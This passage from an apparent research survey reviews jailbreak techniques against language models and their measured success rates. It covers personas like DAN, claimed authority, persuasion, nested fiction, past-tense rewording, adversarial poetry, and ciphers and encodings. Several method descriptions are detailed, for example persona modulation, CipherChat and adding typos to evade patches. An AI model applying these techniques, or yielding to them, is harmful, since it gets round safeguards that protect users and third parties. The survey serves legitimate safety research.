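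| Goal conflict | Prefix injection, refusal suppression, orders to ignore rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of administrator access or a jailbroken state | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, ciphers, rare languages | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | Plain requests | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data. Here it means filling the conversation with misleading material, so *context poisoning* is a clearer name.

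Impersonation was the most common family, appearing in 51% of conversations, but context poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven. Its rate was only two points above impersonation's, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between context poisoning and encoding is wider, but students chose which techniques to use on which tasks, and the tasks were not equally hard. Students broke the arbitrary restriction in 48% of attempts, enough to skew the overall results, so any family they favoured on that task would look better than it was. The 6.4% for plain requests isn't a true baseline for the other rows either, because students didn't try the same requests with and without a jailbreak technique.

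A separate category covered 51 conversations that relied mainly on triggers found earlier by automated search. These conversations succeeded 23.5% of the time, more often than any of the seven families, but the triggers weren't human-crafted.

The counts for paired techniques are small. The best pair, prefix injection with "objective juxtaposition" (placing a legitimate goal beside a harmful one), succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. But prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of all the combined attacks that used it, so there is no sign that adding objective juxtaposition in particular helped. DAN, which the researchers treat as a composite of fiction and goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. They rate it the most effective composite strategy when the arbitrary-restriction task is excluded. Gradual escalation did about as well on its own, succeeding in 12 of 36 conversations.

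### Why the Sapienza rates do not carry over

None of these percentages is a good estimate for a frontier model. Minerva-7B is a small model, and the challenge tested it with a system prompt rather than the classifiers that now protect many commercial products. Many of the tasks, such as extracting a secret word, required no dangerous knowledge, unlike the requests those classifiers are meant to block. FAR.AI's search on Claude Fable 5, described earlier, found no universal jailbreak.

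The families might even rank differently on another model. An encoded request can succeed only if the model can decode it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 showed. Encoding may have had a low success rate in the Sapienza study partly because Minerva-7B couldn't understand the requests.

Hong and colleagues found evidence of this effect in newer models. They put 100 harmful requests to 11 models, first plainly and then rewritten by various attacks. The attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases among five open models, mostly with six to eight billion parameters, but in only 4.2% among six models accessed through online services, including GPT-5.2. Some of the rewritten requests were too difficult for the small models to follow. The attacks produced new harmful answers at about the same rate in both groups, 21.2% and 20.4%.

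The Sapienza conversations also provided a test of automatic labelling, on which large collections increasingly depend. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when the prompt included the taxonomy. It was much worse at naming the techniques, and even with the taxonomy it found on average only 26% of the family labels that people had assigned. This is a reason to check automatic labels against human ones, though the test doesn't measure the quality of the labels in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which used GPT-4 for a different task.

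### What public collections leave out

Public collections underrepresent the prompts that people most want to keep secret. One of Shen's clusters, "Anarchy", took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and its posters had asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The researchers could read those messages because they had joined the Discord servers, but they could not collect prompts from groups they never found or from people who didn't share them.

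Publishing a jailbreak prompt also gives developers a chance to block it. Shen and colleagues tried the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. GPT-3.5's answers to plain questions hardly changed over this period. The November version refused to add one and one when a blocked jailbreak came before the sum, which suggests that OpenAI was now detecting the prompts themselves.

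That protection was shallow, since adding typos to 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged. A low success rate for an old public prompt may therefore only mean that the developer has seen the prompt, so it is weak evidence about the technique. Liu's team had seen something similar with DAN, where version 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. Patching might also partly explain why Yu's success rates were so much lower than Liu's, although the two teams used different questions and scoring rules.

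Language is another gap in these collections. Giarrusso and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset that combined Italian, multi-turn conversations and labels for jailbreak techniques. MultiJail, a multilingual dataset they describe, includes Italian, but its makers translated English jailbreaks into nine languages. Translated prompts can test whether a model still refuses in Italian, but they don't show what jailbreaks Italian speakers would think to write.

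The collections mostly reflect the interests of hobbyists. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen's data, 79% posted a single jailbreak, and only 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. Some clusters served aims that a serious attacker would be unlikely to share. Prompts in the "Toxic" cluster, for example, were written to get profanity in every sentence.

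The posts also tend to contain templates without the requests people put into them, so researchers have to supply their own requests. Shen's team had GPT-4 write 390 questions from OpenAI's list of forbidden uses, and Yu's team wrote 161. The success rates apply to those questions, which may differ from what the people who posted the templates wanted to ask.

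## Role-play, claimed authority and persuasion

The techniques in this family leave the harmful request readable and change the context around it. With a *persona*, the user assigns the model a different identity. With a *claimed privilege*, the user asserts a special entitlement or says the system is in a particular state. With *persuasion*, the user gives the model a reason to help or puts pressure on it, without using either of these.

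In the password assistant example, the castle steward from earlier is a persona. A user who poses as the administrator who set the password is claiming a privilege, and a user who says that forty colleagues can't log in and will lose a day's work is using persuasion.

### Borderline cases

DAN combines a persona with a claimed privilege. *Objective Matters* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning affects safety, describes DAN as a fictional persona that claims unrestricted capabilities. One way to separate the two parts is to delete the character and check whether the prompt still includes a claim that the rules are off. If it does, the prompt also contains a claimed privilege.

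Credentials are harder to classify. Giarrusso and colleagues put claims of administrator access under privilege escalation, along with text in capitals that imitates a command, but they put appeals to experts under persuasion. A user who claims to *be* an expert falls between the two, but fits better under privilege escalation because the user is claiming a right to the answer. A patient who mentions what their doctor told them is only offering someone else's opinion as a reason. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) gives that as an example of a rewording that a worried patient might use without intending an attack.

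A user who claims to be a doctor may be telling the truth, but someone with worse motives could type the same words, as with "fix this code". Whether the answer is a jailbreak depends on who the developer's rule allows to have the information. If it allows doctors, only an impostor who gets the information has jailbroken the model. If it allows nobody, a real doctor who persuades the model to answer has jailbroken it too.

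Models already treat clinicians differently. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions asked as a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers but in 66% of their answers to clinicians, and all 41 showed this pattern. Much of the difference is probably desirable, since a psychiatrist, for example, rarely needs to be told to consult a mental health professional, but someone posing as a clinician could exploit it.

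Claiming authority doesn't always make a model more compliant. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a test of models on questions about eating disorders, false professional authority made Qwen much more compliant, while Gemma mostly kept refusing. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused harmless questions more often when researchers added unverifiable claims of authority. The paper suggests that harmless legal questions are already close to what models learn to refuse, and that adding the claim is enough to trigger a refusal.

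### From DAN to persona modulation

DAN dates from late 2022. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, traces it to the online community, whose members later wrote similar characters. These personas are general-purpose, since each is supposed to answer whatever the user asks.

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a category of harm, picks a specific instruction within it, thinks of a character who would willingly carry it out, and writes a prompt that makes the model play that character. For disinformation, the character was an aggressive propagandist. The team estimated that a successful attack took one to four hours by hand, so they wrote a single prompt that made GPT-4 act as a research assistant and had it do every step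 after the choice of category.

The study used 15 prompts in each of 43 categories and collected three answers to each prompt. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.2% without a persona to 42.5% with one. The same prompts raised Claude 2's rate from 1.4% to 61.0%, and that of Vicuna-33B, an open model, from 0.2% to 35.9%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the automatic classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

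But some of the instructions were innocuous, such as a request to describe the roles of men and women in society, so the low baselines don't show that the models had been refusing. With the persona, a model gave a bigoted answer to the same request. This may be why the method did so well on xenophobia (96% across the three models), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where the character's opinions are themselves the harmful output. Dangerous technical help also requires knowledge. Shah and colleagues did get such help from GPT-4, but their examples come from a version of the method in which a person corrected the assistant's work and continued the conversation, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack.

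### Why a persona changes behaviour

One explanation is obedience. Playing a part is normally a harmless instruction, so a persona exploits competing objectives.

Consistency probably matters too, because a polite refusal is an unlikely continuation once the text establishes a ruthless character. Shah's team found that success depended strongly on the persona they chose. The choice of persona should matter much less if obedience were the whole explanation.

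The novels, scripts and forum posts in a model's training data contain many characters who talk in ways that a company's assistant is not supposed to. A model that has learned to predict such text can imitate these characters.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides some evidence that a persona does more than weaken refusal. The researchers strengthened or suppressed "directions", which are patterns of internal activity that accompany a behaviour. In a role-play test, 38.0% of attacks still succeeded when they only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. The paper attributes this to the persona direction opposing the refusal direction, but it found that opposition only in models that are not transformers. In transformers, the design behind most chat models, the two directions were aligned, so the combined method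 may not work on them.

### Forty ways to persuade a model

The "grandma exploit", an early persuasive jailbreak that a Reddit user posted, relied on an emotional appeal. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) systematically studied such appeals in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques, including logical appeals, expert endorsement, flattery, time pressure, threats and false promises.

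Software wrote the prompts using techniques that people had devised. The team first had GPT-4 rewrite one harmful question three times with each technique. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the resulting 120 examples so that it could paraphrase a new question using any of the techniques. For each technique, it produced 20 versions of each of 42 questions, or 33,600 prompts in total. In a check, 92.9% of them used the intended technique correctly. The study is therefore evidence about human strategies, but not about how well people carry them out.

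GPT-3.5 refused all 42 questions when researchers asked them plainly. Logical appeals and endorsements from authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm, while threats were less effective. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better.

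In a second experiment, the team retrained the paraphraser on 230 successful prompts and attacked five models with 50 new requests. In each trial they went through the 40 techniques until one worked. After ten trials, they had succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama-2 7B, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4. The paraphraser had up to 400 tries at each request and needed only one success, so these figures are less dramatic than they look. On two early Claude models, the team had no successes after three trials.

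Zeng and colleagues concluded from the early trials that a more capable model can be easier to persuade, because they think it understands the argument better. But after three trials, persuasion had succeeded on 88% of requests with GPT-4 and 86% with GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead by the same margin. Capability had a clearer effect on the defences the team tested. Splitting the words of a prompt into unusual pieces cut the success rate to 24% on Llama-2 and 62% on GPT-3.5, but only to 76% on GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4 was better at reading a damaged prompt, not that it was easier to persuade. The results for Claude also suggest that a model's training can matter more than its capability.

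### Persuasion with a control group

Those models are long out of date, but persuasion still affects more recent ones. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that classic persuasion principles raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini from 33% to 72%. In May 2026 the group published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, covering 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

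The researchers asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they compared a persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the authority test, for example, both versions of one prompt cast the model as a chemistry student, but the question came from a stranger in the control version and a famous scientist in the persuasive one. Compliance in the authority test was 25% with the control prompts and 35% with the persuasive ones. Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, with an increase for every combination of model and principle.

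The control group makes this experiment the best evidence that persuasion itself has an effect. It is poor evidence of how often models give dangerous help, because Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances for which the models refused some requests and complied with others. The largest increase in compliance, from 47% to 83%, came from "commitment", a short escalation over several turns in which the user first gets an answer to an easier question. The other six principles raised average compliance from about 34% to 46%.

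The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more resistant than older ones, since the increase was 16 points instead of nearly 40. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the earlier study used a smaller model and an easier request (to insult the user). In the flattery tests, compliance rose from 19% to 26%, even though the models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic.

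Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible cause is training. Models learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and human raters then reward the models for being cooperative. The experiment shows that the effect exists but doesn't test this explanation.

### Old personas and new ones

Many people would object that personas are a solved problem, because developers have trained their models to refuse DAN.

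DAN-style prompting rarely worked, if at all, on two frontier models tested in 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) combined each of six static templates, one of them in the style of DAN, with 7,826 harmful requests. Of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 on Claude Fable 5. Even if the DAN-style template produced all of those successes, it worked only about 1% of the time on Opus and 0.2% on Fable. It is unclear from these figures whether refusal training or a filter kept the rates low.

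A fair test of the conclusion needs personas that developers haven't seen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, produced some with a genetic algorithm. They first removed the names and backgrounds from 35 descriptions of characters in novels and films. A language model then blended and rewrote the descriptions over 40 rounds, and the algorithm kept those that led to the fewest refusals. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 520 harmful requests. The persuasion rows use the method that Zeng's team developed.

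| Attack | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| New persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persuasion and new persona | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The new persona almost eliminated refusals, but GPT-4o deflected the requests instead and still gave hardly any harmful answers. The algorithm had selected for few refusals, not for harmful content, so it may have favoured characters who avoid saying no. Combined with persuasion, though, the persona added almost 17 points. Zhang and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, which ordinary users of a chat service usually can't edit.

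GPT-4o is no longer current either, and the nearest test on 2026 models comes from another part of Franco's study. An uncensored open model rewrote each of the 7,826 requests once, using strategies such as authority, role-play and hypotheticals. A rewrite counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The success rate was 3.0% on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Franco, Fable 5.1 complied with requests that gave plausible professional reasons, such as a researcher studying coercion or a compliance team modelling fraud. Some of its answers began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway, as a list of things to watch out for. Zhang's team saw the reverse, and counting refusals would give the wrong result in both cases.

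Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, which may explain part of the difference. He argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally with every method, but the gap between the Fable models was much smaller when the attacker could search and revise. This argument isn't conclusive, because the attacker's writing skill matters more for a single persuasive message than for a search, which can recover from a weak draft.

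So the objection holds for the famous prompts but not for the family as a whole. The evidence against it is stronger for persuasion and professional pretexts than for personas, since neither Zhang nor Franco tested a new handwritten persona on its own on a 2026 model. Old techniques can also regain effectiveness when revised. In *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reworked 47 published attacks of many kinds, raising their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%.

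## Fiction, hypotheticals and changes of style

With these techniques, the user presents a request as a scene in a story, a thought experiment, an academic or historical question, or a poem. The user doesn't give the model a persona or claim a special right to the answer, and the request stays readable, unlike one in a cipher.

### Purpose and form

A change of *purpose* gives the answer a different use. For example, a user might ask the password assistant to write a scene in which a steward tells a traveller the password, or ask what it would say if it had no secrets. A change of *form* only rewrites the request, for instance as a rhyming couplet, and gives no new reason to answer it. One way to tell the two apart is to remove the story or hypothetical around the request. Without the story, the first example is a plain request for the password. A request written as a poem has nothing around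 it to remove, so recovering the plain request means paraphrasing the poem in prose.

Giarrusso and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their taxonomy groups stories, research pretexts and games with role-play, but it puts rewording that preserves the intent under encoding and obfuscation. The distinction matters for defence because a developer can address rewording by training the model on more forms, but addressing a stated purpose requires deciding whether it justifies the answer.

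### What a story may contain

A novelist may reasonably want help with a crime novel, but instructions that work in reality still work when they appear in a story. The Indian Express reports that a team at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to write a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling the task a "simulation". The model supplied visuals, hashtags and posts for particular platforms, all of which a real campaign could have used.

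A developer could judge such requests by content (whether the text would do harm outside the story) or by intent (what the user wants the text for). Two pairs of requests to the password assistant show how the two approaches differ.

In the first pair, a playwright asks for a scene in which the steward reveals an invented password, then asks for the same scene with the assistant's real password to make it more realistic. She means no harm either time, so a rule based on intent allows both requests, while a rule based on content allows only the first.

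In the second pair, the playwright and an intruder both ask for the scene with an invented password, but the intruder hopes the model will use the real one by mistake. A model following a rule about content can write the scene for both of them as long as the password is invented, but a model following a rule about intent refuses the intruder.

Content is easier to judge than the user's motives, because the model can read the text but can't check why the user wants it. The password is an unusually clear case, though. Technical detail in a novel varies in how usable it is, and the developer has to decide how much to allow.

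Some requests, such as "fix this code", are useful for both attack and defence. According to The Indian Express, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users said they were testing the network's defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. Closing it could also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

### Nested fiction

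In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had models write stories whose characters discuss the harmful request while inventing further stories, several layers deep. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The paper reports the average rating as a percentage of 5. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 20%, so the figures are not success rates.

On one set of harmful requests, the method scored 41.6% on GPT-4, 46.4% on GPT-4o and 71.2% on Vicuna. The persuasion method from Zeng's team scored 30.4%, 28.4% and 40.4% on the same models. GPT-4's result corresponds to an average rating of about 2.1, where a 2 means a warning or a general answer with nothing overtly objectionable. Some individual answers were worse, and the average may combine refusals with harmful replies.

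The results depended heavily on the requests. On a second set of requests, the method scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on all five models tested, close to the score for refusing everything. The score on GPT-3.5 fell from 55.6% on the first set to 22.2% on the second. Scores rose again, to 57.4% on GPT-4o, when another model asked follow-up questions.

Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. A fictional scene had little effect without the layers, and the complete method worked best. Five layers worked better than one, but with too many, models sometimes strayed from the goal.

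The researchers compare the effect to hypnosis and to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. A simpler explanation, also suggested for personas, is that the model follows a harmless instruction and then stays consistent with the text so far. This fits the finding that Llama-2 gave the same harmful text a higher probability after a nested story than after a persuasive prompt or a plain request.

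It is less clear whether the stories contained usable instructions. OpenAI's content detector rated every GPT-4 answer safe, including those the GPT-4 judge had given the top harm score. The researchers take this as evidence that the method gets past filters, but the judge may have overrated the answers. In their example from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the characters make a detailed plan to cut down a stop sign, but it relies on a robotic arm with a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade" and would be of little use to a real vandal.

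### The past tense

Rewording a harmful request as a question about the past can still produce an answer that is useful today. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested this technique on 100 harmful requests. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each request in the past tense up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. They used three judges and repeated the experiment with the future tense.

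| Model | Plain request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

These models are now out of date. Allowing 20 attempts also inflates the difference, but a single past-tense attempt still succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. Changing the judge changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

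Putting a request in the past tense turns it from a request for help into a historical question. Summaries of o1's reasoning sometimes described a request as potentially harmful, but the model then answered anyway because the question was about history. This suggests that the past tense changes the request's purpose as well as its form, which would help explain why the future tense worked less well. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may have included more hypothetical requests than historical ones.

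Their attempt to fix the problem supports the explanation based on training data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the examples, the attack's success rate on 50 unseen requests fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and unnecessary refusals rose only to 6%. A developer can therefore train a model to resist an attack like this once the attack is known, but the model will also refuse more harmless requests.

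Attack success again overstated the harm, because the o1 models often gave general information instead of a detailed recipe, or advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

### Adversarial poetry

Poetry is closer to a pure change of form. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. The team, which included several researchers behind the Sapienza challenge, ran two experiments.

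For the first test, the team wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each poem set a short scene and ended with an explicit instruction, so the poems also contained some fiction. They succeeded in 62% of attempts. The paper gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. Its results table calls the poems the "Top 20", so the team may have selected them from a larger number.

For the second, DeepSeek-R1 converted 1,200 English prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, using some of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The success rate was 8% for the original prompts and 43% for the poems. It rose in all 12 categories of harm, by 25 percentage points for sexual content and 45 for privacy.

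The handwritten column below averages the paper's results for each provider's models.

| Provider | Original prose | Machine-converted poems | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
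| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |

The handwritten poems worked more often against every provider's models, but the two sets contained different requests, so this doesn't show that people write better adversarial verse than DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's 26% combines results that range from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 65% on one of its open models.

Calling the 20 handwritten poems "universal" is generous. By FAR.AI's threshold, which requires a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of requests, they were universal on nine of the 25 models. Smaller models often resisted the poems better than larger models from the same provider. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may not understand the metaphors, or may refuse prompts that look strange.

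### Surface form or faulty scoring

The obvious interpretation is that refusal depends on the surface form of a request, so a model detects danger in plain prose but misses it in verse. But the judges may also have counted harmless answers as harmful, perhaps because a model had only followed the poem's framing.

The scoring rules allow this. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and the rules counted "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer gave no instructions. But the rules also listed a vague discussion of a poem's metaphor as an example of a safe answer. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems.

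Bisconti and colleagues had people label 600 answers, and they report that these labels agreed strongly with the AI judges' verdicts. They call their success rates a likely lower bound, but acknowledge that AI judges tend to overcount unsafe answers. The problem is general because, as Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, almost every jailbreak paper relies on an automated judge for its success rates.

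The researchers also withheld the adversarial poems and published only a harmless imitation. This is a sensible precaution, but readers can't check whether the requests in the poems matched those in the prose, or whether the answers would have helped anyone.

The differences between providers suggest that judge error isn't the whole explanation. The same judges scored every model, so the models must have responded differently to the poems. But faulty judges could still exaggerate the gap if one model refused and another wrote harmless verse.

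Human labels provide better evidence. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on nearly 1,200 pairs of prompts. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose versions and 47% of the poems. The team reports that people checked all the outputs, which makes it less likely that judge error produced the gap.

In a smaller set of 20 hand-labelled pairs, however, 7 poems and 6 prose versions got unsafe answers. With a rise as large as the one in the main set, about 13 poems would have done so. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a real effect, but they raise the possibility that the machine conversion added something besides verse. The published conversion instructions also required each poem to seek practical guidance, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose.

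The same researchers then added and removed poetic features in 30 pairs. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems from jailbreaks into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but vocabulary caused those seven changes, since the rhymes had required milder synonyms for words that usually trigger a refusal. Putting the harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose also changed the results. This is the strongest evidence that surface form matters, and it suggests that word choice matters more than poetry itself.

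Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the next word. A simple classifier using these weights could tell poetry from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it correctly predicted whether an answer would be unsafe only about two thirds of the time. The unsafe answers therefore did not result from the model failing to distinguish poetry from prose.

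### Follow-ups in 2026

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues extended the method to prose in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026). They wrote 40 science-fiction stories containing harmful material and asked models to analyse the plots with categories from Vladimir Propp's study of Russian folktales, which combines fiction with an academic purpose. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, including 47.5% for Anthropic's models and 91% for those from Qwen and Meta. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had answered 10% of the handwritten poems, answered about a third of the stories.

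The scoring rules no longer counted engagement alone as unsafe, so merely engaging with a story should not have counted as a successful attack. But the stories already contained harmful procedures, and a model that repeats one may give the attacker no new information. The paper also doesn't compare the stories with plain versions of the same requests.

These studies come from overlapping teams, so they extend the poetry result rather than independently replicate it. *Voices Across Registers* (2026), which rewrites requests in the styles of fan fiction, has a more careful design because it controls for prompt length and uses four judges, one of which scores how convincing and how specific an answer is. However, an answer counts as a success even if it scores only 2 out of 5 on both measures.

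Most of the models in the poetry study are at least a generation old. Franco's tests on 2026 models included hypotheticals, but his success rates combine several techniques, so they don't show how well a hypothetical, let alone a poem, works by itself on a current model.

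## Encodings, ciphers and low-resource languages

The techniques in this family keep the meaning of a request but change its spelling, code or language. They are the plainest cases of mismatched generalization, because refusal training mostly covers ordinary prose in widely used languages. There are five main kinds:

- Altered spelling: the user misspells words, drops vowels, puts dots between letters or swaps letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. A person can still read the result.
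- Standard encodings: the user writes the request in Base64, Morse code or the number codes that computers use for letters. The rules are public, so the model has probably seen them in training.
- Ciphers explained in the prompt: the user states a rule, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet, and may add examples.
- Pictures and emoji: the user draws a word out of keyboard characters, or puts emoji in place of words or among them.
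- Low-resource languages: the user translates the request into a language with little training text, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

Giarrusso and colleagues put encodings, ciphers and low-resource languages in one family, but they label the languages separately. This is sensible because millions of people speak a language like Zulu at home, whereas people rarely write in Base64 except to a machine.

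### The capability condition

These techniques work only if the model can read the encoded or translated request well enough to answer it but doesn't recognise it as one it should refuse.

Suppose three assistants hold the same password, and a user asks each of them in Morse code to send it back in Morse code. The first can't read Morse and replies with nonsense. The second reads the request and sends the password, because its refusal training contained only plain requests. The third also reads the request but refuses, because it has learned to refuse requests for the password in any form. A weak model is therefore immune, a stronger one is exposed, and a still stronger one may be protected again, but only if the developer extends the safeguards as the model learns to read more. For example, an output filter that searches for the password will miss it in Morse code unless the filter decodes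 Morse too.

The Base64 tests in *Jailbroken*, described earlier, fit the first two stages, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at the first and GPT-4 at the second. In a wider comparison, Chu and colleagues asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 160 forbidden questions, first plainly, then in Base64 and in Zulu. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request | Base64 | Zulu |
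|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 6B | 38% | 2% | 4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 15% | 18% |
| Llama-2 7B | 31% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39% | 1% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 14% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 49% | 76% |

Base64 succeeded less often than plain requests on every model except GPT-4, and Zulu did on every model except the two from OpenAI. Plain requests had high success rates because the questions include topics such as political activities, which the models usually answered. If the models had been able to read the encoded questions, they should have answered many of those too. Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reading ability, which is the simplest explanation, though some models may have refused because the text looked strange.

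The study's results for DrAttack, the request-splitting method mentioned earlier, support this. DrAttack also swaps some words for synonyms, but the text stays in English. Its success rate ranged from 32% to 85% across the eight models, so it didn't depend on a skill that few models have.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker. GPT-4 was no more vulnerable to Zulu prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this may mean only that both could read Zulu. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with renewed protection, since current frontier models can presumably read all the common encodings. But FAR.AI's search covered many techniques besides encoding, and classifiers protected at least one of the models, so the result can't show whether the models themselves have learned to refuse encoded requests.

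### Ciphers and the CipherChat test

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested ciphers more closely with a method they call CipherChat. Their system prompt told the model it was an expert in a cipher, explained how the cipher worked and gave three enciphered examples of harmful answers. They enciphered each request and used software to decode the replies. They took the requests from a Chinese safety benchmark, 199 in each of 11 domains, and tested them in Chinese and English on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

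In the crime domain, people also read 50 replies for each cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4 classified replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the rates of valid and unsafe replies for that domain. A dash means the model produced almost no valid output.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5, valid | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
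|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| English, reversed alphabet | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| English, Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| English, letters shifted three places | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| English, ASCII number codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Chinese, UTF codes | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode codes | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |
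| English, "SelfCipher" | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that more powerful models are less safe when people talk to them in cipher. The results for Morse code and shifted letters clearly support this, because GPT-4 could use both and GPT-3.5 couldn't use either.

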